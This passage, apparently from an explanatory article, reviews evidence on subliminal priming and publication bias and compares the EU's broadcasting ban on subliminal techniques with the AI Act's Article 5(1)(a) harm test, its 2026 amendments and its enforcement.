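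*Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) found that familiar logos could still affect responses after more than five seconds. Critics commonly object that such effects fade within a fraction of a second, long before anyone reaches a shop. The effects lasted longer than critics expected, but still far less than the time until a purchase the next day.

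Reviews of the research are inconclusive. *Subliminal Priming*, a review of the field, found mixed results on advertising. It also treats James Vicary's made-up cinema sales as real findings, which is a good reason not to rely on it heavily.

Part of the dispute is whether participants really failed to see the material. If some of them glimpsed the word, the effect wasn't subliminal. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies), examines how reliably researchers checked this in experiments on grammar.

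Psychologists also disagree about what the brain does with an unseen word. According to *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*, it may process the meaning, or the word may only trigger a response the participant learned during the experiment. Someone who has repeatedly pressed the left key for "cat" might start to press it when "cat" flashes up, without processing the meaning. If learned responses explain most of the results, the results reveal little about a logo in an advertisement, because viewers haven't practised a response to it.

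Another problem is publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and ignore failures. It affects research on goal priming, which uses subtle cues, such as a photograph of an athlete winning a race, to improve people's performance. These cues are often visible, but as with a hidden logo, people may not realise that the cues are influencing them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues reported a moderate-to-large effect in field studies, larger than in the laboratory. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, questioned its choice of studies and made their own selection of 13, with 683 participants in all. They found signs of publication bias and concluded that the evidence fell short of demonstrating an effect. The studies averaged only about 53 participants each, and with so few, a large effect can easily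 be due to chance.

Correcting for publication bias can greatly change a result. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* pooled nine experiments on whether reminders of religion make people share more money with a stranger. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

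| Method | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.52 |
| Trim and fill, which tends to correct too little | 0.09 | −0.19 to 0.38 |
| PET-PEESE, which tends to correct too much | −0.45 | −0.78 to −0.11 |

Even the uncorrected effect could be zero, and the harshest correction reverses its direction. These experiments tested reminders of religion, not hidden pictures, so the results don't directly measure the effect of logos. But they show that little of a modest priming effect may remain after correction.

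Unnoticed words and logos can probably influence some people slightly under favourable conditions. This is weak evidence that a hidden logo appreciably impairs the average person's decisions, especially since these experiments didn't test logos blended into still scenes. A regulator would have a better chance with documents showing that the advertiser meant to manipulate people into something harmful.

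### The older rule for broadcasters

The European Union has a simpler rule for television advertising. Article 9 of *Directive 2010/13/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, requires that commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". A regulator doesn't have to prove that the technique worked, that it harmed anyone or that AI was involved. The same article requires advertising to be readily recognisable, so a broadcaster who hid a sponsor's logo in a drama could break the rules even if the logo had no effect on viewers.

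The broadcasting rule is much narrower in other ways. It covers commercial messages from media service providers, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Audiovisual commercial communications* lists separate provisions for video-sharing platforms. A billboard or a political meme on a message board would fall outside Article 9. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that the Commission presents the AI Act's ban as supporting the older rule, and the two can apply to the same advertisement.

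There is a reasonable case for the AI Act's harm test. The Act covers almost every use of AI, including some in which people may welcome subliminal techniques. The European Commission gives two examples, a chatbot that helps people stop smoking and a language course whose students have agreed to subliminal lessons. A ban without a harm test would outlaw both.

A drawback of the Act's approach is its uncertainty, and Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, criticises the term "significant harm" as ambiguous. Denemark also points out that the Act doesn't classify subliminal systems as high-risk, so a system that uses subliminal techniques but stays below the harm threshold doesn't automatically face the stricter duties on testing and oversight. Extending television's flat ban on subliminal advertising to AI-generated adverts would cover the unnoticed logo without affecting the chatbot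 or the language course.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed some obligations for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

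The new bans are easier to apply because neither requires proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. They also specify when the maker of a general tool is responsible. For example, a company may not sell a system that can easily produce such images unless it has reasonable safeguards. Comparable advice on subliminal techniques appears only in the non-binding guidelines.

The amendments also changed who enforces the ban. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other businesses that use AI. If an advertiser used a chatbot's own image generator to hide a logo, the AI Office could investigate the chatbot's maker and a national authority could investigate the advertiser.

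Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says that because the penalties are so high, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, which makes a case over a hidden logo even less likely.

Enforcement has been slow to start. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and some were late, according to the Council of the European Union's text. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test as one involving incidents at AI laboratories, not hidden images. A national authority may have handled a complaint about subliminal techniques without publicity, but no well-known case has yet shown how regulators or courts would apply Article 5(1)(a) to a picture.
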